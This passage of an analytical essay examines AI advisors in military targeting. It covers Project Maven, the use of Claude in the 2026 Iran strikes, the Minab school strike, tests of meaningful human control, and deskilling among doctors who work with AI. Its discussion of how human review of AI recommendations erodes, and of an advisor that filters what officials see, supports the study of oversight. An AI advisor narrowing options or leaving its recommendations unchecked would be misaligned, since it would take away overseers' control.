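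Only relative speed matters in this example, a point many of Boyd's readers have missed. Tremblay, in *Shaping and Adapting*, a Marine Corps University paper, complains that military institutions came to prize absolute speed and efficiency over relative speed and effectiveness. Chuck Spinney, one of Boyd's closest associates, similarly distinguishes quickness from raw speed in Slightly East of New's *Speed versus Quickness*.

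Other critics go further and argue that orientation, the quality of a side's understanding, matters more than speed of any kind. The origin of the OODA loop supports them. According to INFORMS's *OODA Loop* (2010), Boyd began by asking why American F-86 fighters did so well against MiG-15s in the Korean War. Differences in speed, manoeuvrability, weapons and training could not account for the results. Boyd credited the F-86's cockpit, which gave its pilot a wider view of where the enemy was and where he might go next. Orientation also sits at the centre of the 1995 diagram, as Slightly East of New's *The OODA Loop and Lean* points out.

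On this reading, a slower side that understands the situation better can still win, which weakens premise 2. But an AI advisor may also improve a side's orientation by combining more information than a staff could read. The side as a whole would then be well oriented while its commander understood little and would be deferring to the AI.

### Hyperwar

In 2017 John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain, the head of an AI company, made an extreme case for speed in an article called "On Hyperwar". C4ISRNET's *Emerging hyperwar signals AI-fueled, machine-waged future of conflict* (2017) describes the article's vignettes of autonomous weapons that make decisions, manoeuvre and attack in real time without people. The American Security Project, a Washington think tank, quotes its definition of hyperwar as conflict in which human decision-making is "almost entirely absent" from the loop.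 Allen and Husain expected each cycle to become nearly instantaneous as a result. Their *When machines will do the planning, executing, and adapting* attributes the change to several technologies arriving together, including computer vision, better sensors, fast networks and computers small enough to use at the front.

People become the slow part of the cycle once software speeds up the rest. Suppose a cycle takes an hour, of which staff spend 50 minutes gathering and passing on information and 10 minutes judging it. Software that does the first part a hundred times faster cuts it to 30 seconds, so the whole cycle takes ten and a half minutes and human judgment accounts for 95 per cent of it. Even faster software could save at most another 30 seconds. A rival with the same software that drops the ten minutes of judgment can complete 21 cycles in the same time.

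The argument therefore depends largely on what the rival chooses. General Chris Donahue, who commanded the army corps that used Maven in support of Ukraine, said of automation, "Your adversaries are going to choose for you that you have to do this." The quotation comes from Katrina Manson's book *Project Maven*, which Kraus (2026) reviews in *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*. The Cipher Brief's *The Limits of Human Oversight at Machine Speed* makes the same argument about adversaries who might remove the human from the loop, but confines it to decisions where the speed gap between attack and defence is becoming decisive. It recommends that people keep making the decisions in planning and intelligence analysis, where Maven is mostly used.

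Allen and Husain acknowledged the risks of hyperwar. Their *AI Will Change War* (2021) calls for safer AI systems that can explain their outputs. But an explanation is useful only if someone has time to read it. Thom Hawkins, an army project officer for AI writing for the Modern War Institute at West Point, warns that a shorter decision loop leaves commanders less time to understand a system's logic, and that inexperienced leaders may defer to the system more than veterans do.

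### From sensor data to a strike

The Pentagon began Project Maven in 2017 to search drone video for objects, because its drones were recording far more than analysts could watch. The software company Palantir later built the Maven Smart System around that work. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, explains how a target passes through the system.

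In 2024 the version of Maven used by Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, collected data from 179 sources, including satellites, drones, radar and intercepted signals. Computer-vision models search the imagery and draw a yellow box around each possible target. Analysts see the results on one map, with the positions of friendly forces and civilians. When a user selects a target, an algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike it, and the user can compare their distance, fuel and time to strike. The user can order the attack from the same screen and watch its effects.

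Language models became part of the process after November 2024, when Palantir brought Anthropic's model Claude onto classified networks. They let users ask questions in ordinary language, look for patterns across thousands of detections and draft courses of action. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that commanders can also ask for targets of a certain kind, such as radar stations, ranked by strategic importance. After an attack, the system can read the damage reports and produce a new list within minutes.

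Accounts differ on whether Claude has helped find targets. In Bateman and Manson's *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (2026), a podcast interview, Manson says that language models speed up the steps leading to a decision but do not find targets through computer vision. Olson (2026), in *Claude AI Helped Bomb Iran. But How Exactly?*, cites a Wall Street Journal report that Central Command used Claude for "target identification" as well as intelligence assessments and simulated battles. Both could be true if Claude picked targets from detections made by other models.

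*Building the Tech Coalition* (Probasco, 2024) describes how soldiers still confirm what an object is, reduce the list to lawful targets, set priorities, assign each target to a unit and get approval from the chain of command. The military has thus delegated much of the analysis and part of the recommendation, but has kept the order to fire.

How much judgment people use at each step varies. One officer told Manson about rapidly agreeing with the algorithm: "Accept. Accept. Accept." But soldiers in Probasco's study noticed when changing weather made an algorithm less accurate, and had its developers improve it. A reviewer can check a yellow box by looking at the picture inside it, but needs knowledge of the wider war to check that one target matters more than another or that the list leaves out nothing important.

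### Twenty people, two thousand people

The best-known figure for Maven's effect comes from Scarlet Dragon, a series of exercises in which the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps practised finding and firing on targets. Probasco and her colleagues observed one in June 2023 and interviewed participants until February 2024. They report that a cell of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the 2003 Iraq war's targeting cell, which had more than 2,000 staff and was reputedly the most efficient in US military history.

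The difference is large, but the comparison is rough. Probasco does not publish the measure of performance, because Maven is still in operational use. The Iraq cell worked in a real war, whereas the exercises ended with live fire at practice targets. Satellites, networks and ordinary software had also improved over twenty years, so AI does not account for the whole difference. Even if the true saving were a tenth as large, a staff without Maven would need ten times as many people to keep up, which supports premise 2 for this kind of work.

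Other figures cover smaller parts of the process. The Missile Defense Advocacy Alliance reports that the time needed to send targeting data fell from 12 hours in 2020 to under a minute. This is a gain in communication speed, which doesn't require anyone to think less carefully. An anonymous official told Manson that computer vision makes targeting ten times faster and that language models make it five times faster again. The 18th Airborne Corps used Maven to find Russian equipment in Ukraine, and sent 70 possible targets on some days and 267 on the busiest.

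Deciding faster helps little if the detections are wrong. Kraus writes that more than half of Maven's were wrong in its first deployment, in Somalia from late 2017, though an algorithm also spotted a person hiding in bushes whom every human screener had missed. In tests reported in early 2024, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps. Maven did worse outside the deserts that dominated its training data. CSIS says its performance has since improved dramatically but gives no newer accuracy figure. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on Maven's performance in Iran, according to *AI at war* (Pigman, 2026).

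The 2024 figures allow a rough estimate of how much human review helped. Suppose Maven labels 1,000 objects and gets 600 right. A reviewer who judges each label independently, and is right 84 per cent of the time, will approve 504 of the correct labels and 64 of the 400 wrong ones. A reviewer who accepts everything will approve all 400 wrong ones. Real reviewers are probably somewhere in between, because they see the software's answer first and some pictures are hard for both people and software. The independent reviewer also rejects 96 correct labels, so a commander who wants as many targets as possible has a reason to discourage independent review.

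### One target every 86 seconds

US forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war with Iran, which began on 28 February 2026. CSIS calls this ten times what was possible before Maven. Admiral Brad Cooper, the head of Central Command, described the campaign as nearly "double the scale" of the opening assault on Iraq in 2003, according to Bloomberg's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026). These comparisons are hard to reconcile, because if US forces reached about half the scale in 2003 without Maven, the software can hardly have increased the possible number of strikes tenfold. That number also depends on aircraft, missiles and bases.

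A thousand targets in a day is an average of one every 86 seconds. The pace later fell, according to figures from Manson, Pigman and Klare.

| Period of the war | Targets struck | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| First 24 hours | more than 1,000 | 86 seconds |
| First 10 days | about 6,000 | 144 seconds |
| After three weeks | 300 to 500 a day | 173 to 288 seconds |
| First 38 days | more than 13,000 | 253 seconds |

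It is tempting to conclude that officers had 86 seconds to review each target on the first day. But the interval between strikes is a rate for the whole force, and many people can review different targets at once. If each target needs one reviewer and all the work happens on the day,

average review time = reviewers × hours worked ÷ targets

Twenty people working around the clock would have 29 minutes for each of 1,000 targets, and 200 people would have almost five hours. Planners can also prepare targets long before a war. If they had approved 800 of the 1,000 in earlier months, 20 people would have nearly two and a half hours for each of the other 200. But a target approved months earlier needs to be checked again if the site may have changed. One of the first day's strikes hit a school in a building that had once been part of a military base.

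Manson separates targets chosen in advance from "dynamic" ones, which move or which nobody had selected beforehand. She reports that Maven has helped with the second kind, for which review has to be quick. Neither she nor CSIS says how many of the 1,000 were dynamic or how many people reviewed them, so the review time is unknown. Cooper's statement that AI helps leaders to decide "faster than the enemy can react" repeats Boyd's argument almost word for word, but does not include how long they spent deciding.

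The army's goal for Maven is a better indication of where the pressure could lead. Probasco describes it as 1,000 high-quality decisions an hour to choose or dismiss targets, which is one every 3.6 seconds. If one person in a cell of 20 handled each decision, that person would have 72 seconds for it, and less if anyone in the cell reviewed the work. If a proper check took ten minutes, the cell could check only 120 decisions an hour, or 12 per cent of them. The army would have to hire more people, accept simpler checks or leave most of the decisions unchecked.

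### Whether the time saved goes to judgment

Maven's defenders reply that analysts had little time for judgment before it existed. Drew Cukor, the Marine colonel who first ran the project, said in March 2026 that his staff used to spend about 3 per cent of their time analysing data and 97 per cent collecting it. They consulted separate systems, some of which produced only paper printouts. Much of what the military collected went unseen, so it could not inform anyone's judgment. In 2022 the technology chief of Maxar, a commercial satellite company, estimated that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images. CSIS therefore holds that Maven can speed up decisions without losing rigour.

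The defenders also argue that better information saves lives. During the US withdrawal from Kabul in 2021, a drone strike that did not use Maven killed ten civilians, and one member of the Maven team blamed the delay in applying AI to drone video. Another, who had seen American forces fire on their own side in 2011, told Manson that an algorithm would have recognised the pattern and not fired. Nobody can test either claim now. Kraus accepts that AI may spot civilians whom people miss, but adds that easier targeting may encourage commanders to order more strikes, so the net effect on civilian deaths is unclear.

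If 2,000 people each spend 3 per cent of their time on analysis, as Cukor's percentages suggest, they do the work of 60 full-time analysts. The cell of 20 in the exercises can do the work of 20 at most, even if it no longer collects any data. Each analyst has much more time to think, but the cell as a whole gives its targets at most a third as much human analysis as the old one did for the same performance. Cukor was speaking loosely and not about the Iraq cell in particular, so the exact fraction means little. An organisation can use the time it saves for more careful judgment, a smaller staff or more targets. In the exercises, much of it went towards a smaller staff, and the army's goal of 1,000 decisions an hour would put it towards more targets.

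Faster collection can also speed up the work only so much. By Cukor's account, eliminating collection time entirely would make the work about 33 times faster. If the official's tenfold and fivefold gains multiply to fifty, some of that gain must come from shorter or automated analysis.

Boyd's critics are more concerned with what the extra speed is for. Manson observes that Russia misjudged Ukraine's will to fight, and that destroying many targets does not by itself win a war. Bateman, a former Pentagon adviser, recalls the military's earlier attachment to body counts. Maven improves orientation in the narrow sense of knowing where things are, but orientation also includes judging whether destroying them will end the war. Carrying out 1,000 strikes in a day leaves little time to see how an enemy responds before the next strikes.

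### A permanent programme

On 9 March 2026, ten days into the war, Deputy Defense Secretary Steve Feinberg signed a memo ordering that Maven become a "program of record" by the end of September, a status that gives a programme its own line in the defence budget and a place in five-year spending plans. DefenseScoop's *Feinberg's new Maven directive sets AI-enabled decision-making as 'the cornerstone' for CJADC2* (2026) reports that Feinberg said the change was needed to maintain "decision advantage", and that he wanted AI-enabled decision-making to be "the cornerstone" of a network linking all US sensors, weapons and commanders. The Pentagon then asked for $2.3 billion for Maven and a related system in its 2027 budget.

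Virginia Burger of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog group, told DefenseScoop that Maven was now as permanent as a Pentagon programme can be. Permanence may improve oversight in some ways. The memo also promised rigorous testing standards and clear accountability, Bloomberg (2026) reported, and Emelia Probasco expected it to prompt the armed services to organise proper training. She noted that Maven had grown so quickly because it had so little formal structure. Much of the reliance on it therefore predates the rules.

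A former senior defence official was more worried about what Maven might become. The official told DefenseScoop that a platform from which the military commands its forces is "fundamentally different" from software that displays the battlefield and proposes targets for people to review. The official thought Palantir's position would be secure for a decade if its product became the single platform for command.

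These changes resemble a ratchet because each one makes it harder to go back. Palantir says the number of users has doubled every six months for more than two years, and CSIS estimates from this that Maven has about 80,000. By September 2026, Maven had replaced "six, eight, ten" older systems, according to the Pentagon's AI chief, quoted in *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (Croxton, 2026). A command that wanted to work without Maven would need those systems back, along with hundreds of people who still had the skills to run them. The doctrine of decision advantage would not justify the expense, because the command would become slower.

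### Removing one company's model

The Pentagon soon had to find out how easily it could remove Claude from the system. Anthropic refused to let the military use Claude for mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons, and the Pentagon insisted on access for any lawful use. In late February 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Claude within six months, and the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk. Olson writes that Central Command was using Claude hours later in the first strikes on Iran.

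The order allowed six months, so the command was not disobeying it. But the episode shows that when doubts about an advisor arise just before an operation, there may be no time to replace it. When the war began, the choice was between Claude and no language model at all. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, said the department had been "single-threaded on one vendor". Other companies had good models, but connecting one to a classified network takes a lot of work, and only Anthropic's was in place.

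Michael told reporters that about 90 per cent of the classified work had moved to other models by 10 September and that Maven had switched "months ago", as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*. The Pentagon did not fully stop using Claude until October. Citing the BBC, 정 (2026) reports in *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* that it had missed its end-of-August target because Claude was built into so many systems. Palantir's technology chief, Shyam Sankar, said that the change had no operational impact, according to Stan (2026) in *Palantir's Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic's AI*. Sankar has an interest in saying so because Palantir sells Maven, but no public evidence contradicts his claim.

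If Sankar is right, dependence on a particular supplier was temporary. Michael now calls relying on one model a mistake and wants several available, because the leading developer can change from month to month. With several models already on classified networks, a command could also drop a model it had come to doubt without waiting months for a replacement. He said Maven users preferred newer versions of ChatGPT to Claude and found xAI's Grok much faster than either.

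However, every replacement for Claude was another AI model. Neither Michael nor Sankar mentioned giving any of its work back to people, and staff inside the department are under pressure to use AI more. One official told Vincent that staff on a separate, unclassified AI platform had been ordered not to enter the official's office with work they hadn't run through AI at least once.

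## The Minab school strike and the tests of meaningful human control

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the war with Iran, a missile strike destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab and killed about 160 people, most of them children. US forces were using Maven that day, and commanders could still refuse any target. The case bears on premise 4, that people cannot check most of what an AI advisor does in the time available. It also raises the question of what a person's approval must involve to count as control.

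### Standards for control over the use of force

Article 36, a British campaign group, brought the phrase "meaningful human control" into the debate on autonomous weapons in 2013. It wanted governments to guarantee this control over every individual attack, and it named three requirements. The people planning an attack must have adequate information about the target, including why it was suggested. A person must start the attack by a deliberate act. Those who assess the information and carry out the attack must answer for the result.

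In 2018 the philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven defined meaningful human control more generally, with two conditions that a person cannot satisfy just by pressing a button. Under the tracking condition, the whole system of people and machines must respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. If commanders do not want to bomb schools and a building on their list becomes a school, the list should change. Under the tracing condition, the outcome must be traceable to at least one person who understands what the system can do and recognises their own moral responsibility for it.

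US policy is looser. A Pentagon directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. Maven does not fire weapons, so the directive may not cover it, but the phrase has become the usual American standard for military AI. In *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, Kahn (2025) illustrates why less human control can be better with the example of Navy pilots, who keep their hands off the stick while a catapult launches their F/A-18 from a carrier because the flight computer sets the angle more reliably than they can.

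But this flexibility lets officials call almost any amount of judgment appropriate. In its *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026), the US advocacy group ARI objects that federal law does not clearly stop AI-enabled weapons from killing people without real human control. ARI wants whoever approves a target to have "enough time and information to exercise genuine judgment".

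### How the school stayed on the target list

The school building once belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images examined by The New York Times (2026) show that it was fenced off from the base between 2013 and 2016. The watchtowers near it disappeared, three public entrances opened, and a sports field was painted on the asphalt. The school also had its own website, Air Force Times reports. Anyone can verify these facts, although the exact date the school opened is unclear.

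Accounts of what happened inside the US military are less certain because they come mostly from officials describing an unpublished inquiry. In 2019 an intelligence analyst noticed the changes and recorded them in a digital tool. The tool had no link to the database the military uses to develop targets, according to a Los Angeles Times report summarised in The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*. In the Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike*, a US official similarly said that one analyst had identified the school as early as seven years before, but that the people developing targets did not know of it.

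The central database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual entry, and its automated replacement is years late. Analysts reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected its record. The Defense Intelligence Agency therefore passed the building to Central Command as a military target, and officers there created coordinates from the outdated data, according to people briefed on the preliminary findings who spoke to The New York Times. Checking a separate list of protected sites, such as schools and hospitals, might have revealed the mistake. But a former Pentagon official told the Associated Press that this list was widely known to be out of date, and that work on updating it stopped when Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office responsible.

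Accounts differ on what the school was mislabeled as. Bloomberg's sources said it was labeled a Revolutionary Guard facility. In the Washington Post's story, as published in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), one person familiar with the strike said the military had identified the building as a factory, and another did not know whether officials had confused it with a nearby arms depot.

People involved in the internal review told Bloomberg that Maven then recommended the site, among others, for attack on the first day, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026).

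Less is known about the approval than about the other stages. Military experts told Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, that human reviewers would have looked over such a target again in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike. It is unclear whether anyone asked for a closer comparison of old and new images, or whether Central Command used target vetting, an optional procedure that tests the intelligence behind a target. Bloomberg's sources said that civilian-harm specialists did not assess the site. Hegseth had cut Central Command's team for assessing civilian casualties from ten people to one.

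When teachers heard that bombs were falling on Tehran, they began phoning parents to collect their children, and some children were still waiting when the strike came. A UN fact-finding mission reported that two cruise missiles hit the school. In *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis from March, Orenstein (2026) describes three strikes and asks whether anyone reassessed the target after the first.

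Reported death tolls range from 156 to about 180. Airwars, a research group that tracks conflicts, has the best documented count. It identified 157 victims by name, including 123 children, and puts the total between 157 and 168. The UN mission also reported 157 deaths. Iranian state media have given figures of 168 and at least 175, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gives about 180.

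The evidence of US responsibility is strong. No other country in the war uses Tomahawk missiles, and a verified video shows one hitting the neighbouring base that day. The preliminary findings also blamed a US targeting mistake, though President Trump has said he does not think US forces did it. According to KEYT, lawmakers say that a general from outside Central Command submitted a first version of the inquiry's report in April and that Central Command then held on to it. The Pentagon had still not released the findings by 26 November, when *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reviewed the case.

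### Bad data, overreliance and the final call

Semafor's sources blamed people, telling Albergotti in March that analysts had missed the school or failed to enter it in the database, though an internet search would have found it. They said planners had probably put the base on a list compiled over decades, whereas the military mostly uses AI to identify moving or unknown targets. Officials also told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error.

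Six months later, Bloomberg's sources named several causes. They agreed that the record was wrong, but added that some Central Command staff had trusted Maven's recommendations too much. Work on target lists that had taken hours in earlier conflicts now took minutes. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026), a summary of the same investigation, also lists compressed timelines among the failures.

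David Petraeus, a retired US general, said in October that he believed a person had made the final decision. He was giving his own assessment, not reporting a finding. His view is consistent with both other explanations, since a person can approve a target because of a bad record, too much trust in software, or both.

The main disagreement is whether Maven's recommendation made anyone less careful. Bloomberg's sources are probably better placed to know, because they took part in the review and spoke after most of it was done. But officers who may face blame have a motive to fault the software, just as Maven's supporters have a motive to fault the database. Several independent news organisations have reported that the record was outdated, so that claim is well supported. Overreliance on Maven is plausible, but the public can't yet judge how much it contributed to the strike.

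### Applying the tests to each step

| Step | Article 36's demand | Tracking | Tracing | US directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The building becomes a school | Not applicable, since nobody is planning an attack | This is the fact that later steps should reflect | Not applicable | Not applicable |
| An analyst records the change in 2019 | Not yet applicable, but planners will need this information | The analyst responds to the change, the organisation does not | Nobody is known to have had the duty to pass the note on | Not applicable |
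| The database keeps the old label | Planners lack adequate information | Fails | Doubtful, because several agencies share the duty to correct it | Silent on databases |
| Maven recommends the site | Unknown whether staff saw why | Fails, because the recommendation follows the label and not the building | Doubtful if staff overrated Maven | Depends on what counts as "appropriate" |
| A commander approves the strike | A deliberate act, but on bad information and with nobody publicly accountable | Fails | Unknown until the inquiry names someone who understood the system | Probably met |

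A military could point to the approval as proof of human control even though the target failed the tracking test years before Maven recommended it. On 16 September 2026, witnesses told Congress that human approval may not be enough to control AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*). Steven Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment, a witness at the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission's *Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* hearing, told O'Connor that operators have an "exceedingly small" amount of time to make sure targets are legitimate.

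Tracing is difficult here because so many people had a duty to check. Orenstein lists the Defense Intelligence Agency and the targeting officers, military lawyers and commander in the approval chain. A lawyer who relied on the agency's label would have found nothing wrong. The offence of dereliction of duty in US military law is roughly similar to the tracing condition. Prosecutors must prove that a particular person had a duty, knew or should have known of it, and neglected it, but not that anyone meant to hit a school. If each office assumed that another had verified the building, prosecutors may struggle to find that person.

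A bill before Congress would strengthen the US standard by making appropriate human judgment a legal requirement, according to the Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Beyer, Barrett, Jacobs Introduce Bipartisan Legislation Requiring Human Control Over Autonomous Weapons* (2026). Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026) adds that commanders would have to verify AI-generated targets using a source other than AI. At Minab, that source could have been the outdated database, and an officer who compared Maven's recommendation with it would have found that they agreed. A check can catch an error only if its source does not share that error, whether or not the source uses AI.

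### Whether it could have happened without AI

A very similar error happened without AI in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps to identify a building in Belgrade as the headquarters of a Yugoslav arms agency. Military planners assumed the CIA had verified the site, and the resulting air strike hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. Old data was still common in the mid-2010s, when some US target records for Syria were 10 or 20 years out of date.

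AI could still have made such an error more likely by increasing the number of targets or weakening the review. The expected number of strikes on wrongly labelled sites is

N × p × (1 − c)

where N is the number of targets, p is the share with a wrong label, and c is the share of those that reviewers catch. Suppose that 2 per cent of labels are wrong and reviewers catch 90 per cent of them. A list of 100 targets then leads to 0.2 mistaken strikes on average, and a list of 1,000 leads to 2. If the faster pace means that reviewers catch only 80 per cent, the longer list leads to 4, twenty times as many as the short one, although the database is no worse. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on reducing civilian harm, made a similar point to O'Connor. In his experience civilian deaths often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and AI that copies current military tasks can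 speed up that kind of error.

None of this shows that people lacked the time to find the school. If an internet search and a check of recent satellite imagery take ten minutes per site, 20 people could check 1,000 sites in a little over eight hours, well within the usual review period of 24 to 48 hours. A full comparison of old and new imagery might take two hours per site, which would keep the same 20 people busy for more than four days. But the base was a fixed installation, and planners had known about it for years. On the available evidence, the Minab strike is weaker support for premise 4 than the campaign's speed suggests. People could have checked for a school but did not, which is closer to automation bias or ordinary negligence than to deference.

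### The triage trap

*The Triage Trap* (Talbert, 2026), published by War on the Rocks six weeks before the strike, described another way to lose control. Talbert, a US Army Reserve officer and data scientist, argues that a commander with full authority to decide can still have no real choice if software has already determined which options the commander sees. Unlike automation bias, where the commander can still see the alternatives, the triage trap leaves only one target to approve or reject. Warning officers not to trust the software too much would not help them notice a missing option.

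Talbert describes a training exercise in which an AI system monitored a hotel's cameras. A role-player left by a side exit in a simple disguise, with their head lowered. The AI gave that camera's feed a low priority and promoted better matches from elsewhere. Only after another sensor suggested that someone had left did an analyst rewind the footage and recognise the person by their uneven walk. An opponent who learns what the software overlooks can exploit those gaps.

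This is the agenda control that RAND's formal model describes, applied to a military staff. Talbert recommends several safeguards:

- The person who finds a target should not be the one who authorises the attack.
- The software should hide its confidence score until an analyst has recorded an initial judgment.
- Whoever authorises a strike should first explain in one sentence why the target qualifies at that moment.
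- Doctrine should specify when the software has to present competing explanations, other targets or its own uncertainty.

He accepts that these measures require more staff and time, and would relax some of them for missile defence, where seconds matter. He thinks the delay is acceptable for deliberate strikes.

The Minab strike fits the argument only in part. The missing option was a different description of the same building, recorded in an analyst's 2019 note. An unlinked database, rather than an AI ranking, kept that description from commanders, so an organisation can fall into something like the triage trap without any AI. Most of the safeguards would have been too weak. Two officers relying on the old record would have agreed, and "this building belongs to the Revolutionary Guard" would have met the requirement for a one-sentence reason. A duty to present competing explanations could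 have worked, but only if the software had access to the note or to public information about the school.

### More AI checks and more human review

Central Command responded by giving Maven some of that access. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026), a September article that draws on Bloomberg's reporting, describes dozens of changes to the system. Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies and help analysts work out whether a building has a military or civilian use, but it cannot correct the central database. Central Command also added more publicly available information and strengthened the procedures for reviewing planned targets before a strike. Pentagon officials stress that people still make the decisions and that Maven does not select or remove targets by itself.

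It is reasonable to see these changes as repairs. The military had the crucial information but did not get it to the people who needed it, and software can search public sources and compare images for thousands of sites without tiring. Lewis complains that armed forces rarely ask for features that prevent civilian harm, but this time Central Command apparently did.

The changes also give AI more of the analysis. Previously, a person was responsible for noticing that a building had become a school. Talbert considers "The AI already checked that" one of the most dangerous phrases in an operations centre, and staff now have more reason to say it. If Maven both recommends a site and checks it, the same blind spot could affect both steps. There is little evidence so far that AI makes targeting safer. In *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, Shabibi (2026) finds no evidence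 that Maven has reduced harm or improved accuracy.

An invented example shows how both readings can be right. Suppose that 20 of 1,000 sites have outdated labels and that reviewers without the new tool would find 10 of them. The tool flags 18 of the 20, along with 50 sites whose labels are correct. If people examine only the 68 flagged sites and recognise every real error among them, two errors remain instead of 10. But nobody looks at the other 932 sites, so the safety of any schools among them depends entirely on the software.

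Central Command could limit this dependence by having people check a random sample of unflagged sites against original sources. It could also test the tool on known cases, including the records for Minab as they stood before the strike. It should also find out what each strike hit because, as Lewis says, a military that does not assess the effects of its operations cannot tell whether its tools are making things better or worse.

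### Tests for strategic advice

The tests of meaningful human control assume an identifiable attack that somebody approves. But over several weeks, an AI advisor's strategic advice might influence which rival a government fears, which negotiations it begins and which precautions it takes, without anyone approving an overall plan. A practical solution is to apply the tests to every step that would be hard to reverse, such as cutting off a data centre or signing an agreement with one of the competing AI systems.

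Before taking such a step, officials should be able to trace the claims the decision depends on to the original evidence, check how old that evidence is, and look for evidence the advisor did not supply. This may be harder than at Minab, where the school had a website. In a contest between AI systems, the only evidence could be network records that the advisor collected. A second set of sensors under separate control would then be valuable, but the government would have to install it before the window opened.

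An advisor that recommends cutting off the data centre should also show the officials the best options it rejected, including doing nothing, and the strongest innocent explanation of the suspicious traffic. The officials can't tell from this list which options the advisor missed, so a few people should work out options without seeing the advisor's.

Approval has little value if there is no time to refuse. The time available for people to judge a recommendation is

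length of the window − time to produce the advice − time to carry out the decision

If the advice takes 6 minutes and the decision takes half an hour to carry out, a 12-hour window leaves officials more than 11 hours to judge the advice, and a 72-minute window leaves them 36 minutes. If the whole window were 36 minutes or less, they would have no time to judge the advice, even if the procedure still required a signature.

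Finally, a named person should be able to explain, without relying on the advisor's rating, why the chosen option was better than the next best one, what the advisor tends to get wrong, and what evidence would have changed the decision. Colleagues can test this with questions whose answers are not in the advisor's briefing. The officer who approved the Minab target could presumably have said that the building belonged to the Revolutionary Guard, but a question about the age of the images would have tested whether the officer knew they were seven years old.

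## Loss of skill among doctors who work with AI

Most safeguards against a mistake like Minab depend on officers who can judge a target without the software. If working with AI every day weakens that ability, people may be unable to check an advisor even when they have plenty of time, which would strengthen premise 4. The most direct evidence comes from medicine, because hospitals routinely record how often doctors find what they are looking for, and some have recorded this both with and without AI.

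### A fall in detection at four Polish centres

In a colonoscopy, a doctor inspects the bowel with a camera and removes adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. The usual measure of quality is the adenoma detection rate, the share of procedures in which the doctor finds at least one. In late 2021 four Polish centres introduced software that marks possible growths on the screen. It switched on automatically on some days and stayed off on others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compared procedures done without the software in the three months before it arrived and the three months after.

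The detection rate fell from 28.4 per cent (226 of 795 patients) to 22.4 per cent (145 of 648), a drop of 6 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged almost 28 years of experience. On days with AI they found adenomas in 25.3 per cent of patients, which was more than without it but no better than before the software arrived. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that some earlier trials may have overstated the benefit of AI, because the doctors in the comparison group had become worse at working alone.

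The study was observational, and other things changed at the same time. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which freed capacity, and the number of procedures rose from 795 to 1,382. Busier doctors may have looked less carefully, but nobody recorded how long they spent inspecting the bowel. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, stresses that omission and thinks statistical adjustment probably didn't remove all the differences between the two groups of patients. The biggest falls came at the two centres with the highest initial rates, as one would expect if those rates were partly due to luck. The number of advanced adenomas per procedure hardly changed.

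In a letter to the journal, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) accepted the fall but described it as "skill reallocation". Doctors who rely on software to spot growths may focus on other parts of the examination, which is harmless until the software fails or misleads them. Budzyń and two co-authors replied in the same issue that they had designed the study to generate hypotheses, and called for proper trials.

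### Trials that found no lasting loss

A Norwegian trial has since tested for a lasting effect. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before AI, with AI and after its removal. Experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 per cent of procedures before AI, 26.7 per cent with it and 27.2 per cent after its removal. Inexperienced doctors improved from 31.9 to 39.5 per cent with AI, then dropped to 36.3 per cent without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, their final rate was no better or worse than their starting rate.

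This result is compatible with the Polish one. The Norwegian doctors had stopped using AI when the last phase began, whereas the Polish doctors were still switching between aided and unaided days. Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the loss may be temporary. The trial does not rule out a moderate lasting loss, since its margin of error for experienced doctors includes a fall from 28 to about 23 per cent. AI also did not help the experienced doctors while it was on, so they may have paid it little attention and never come to rely on it.

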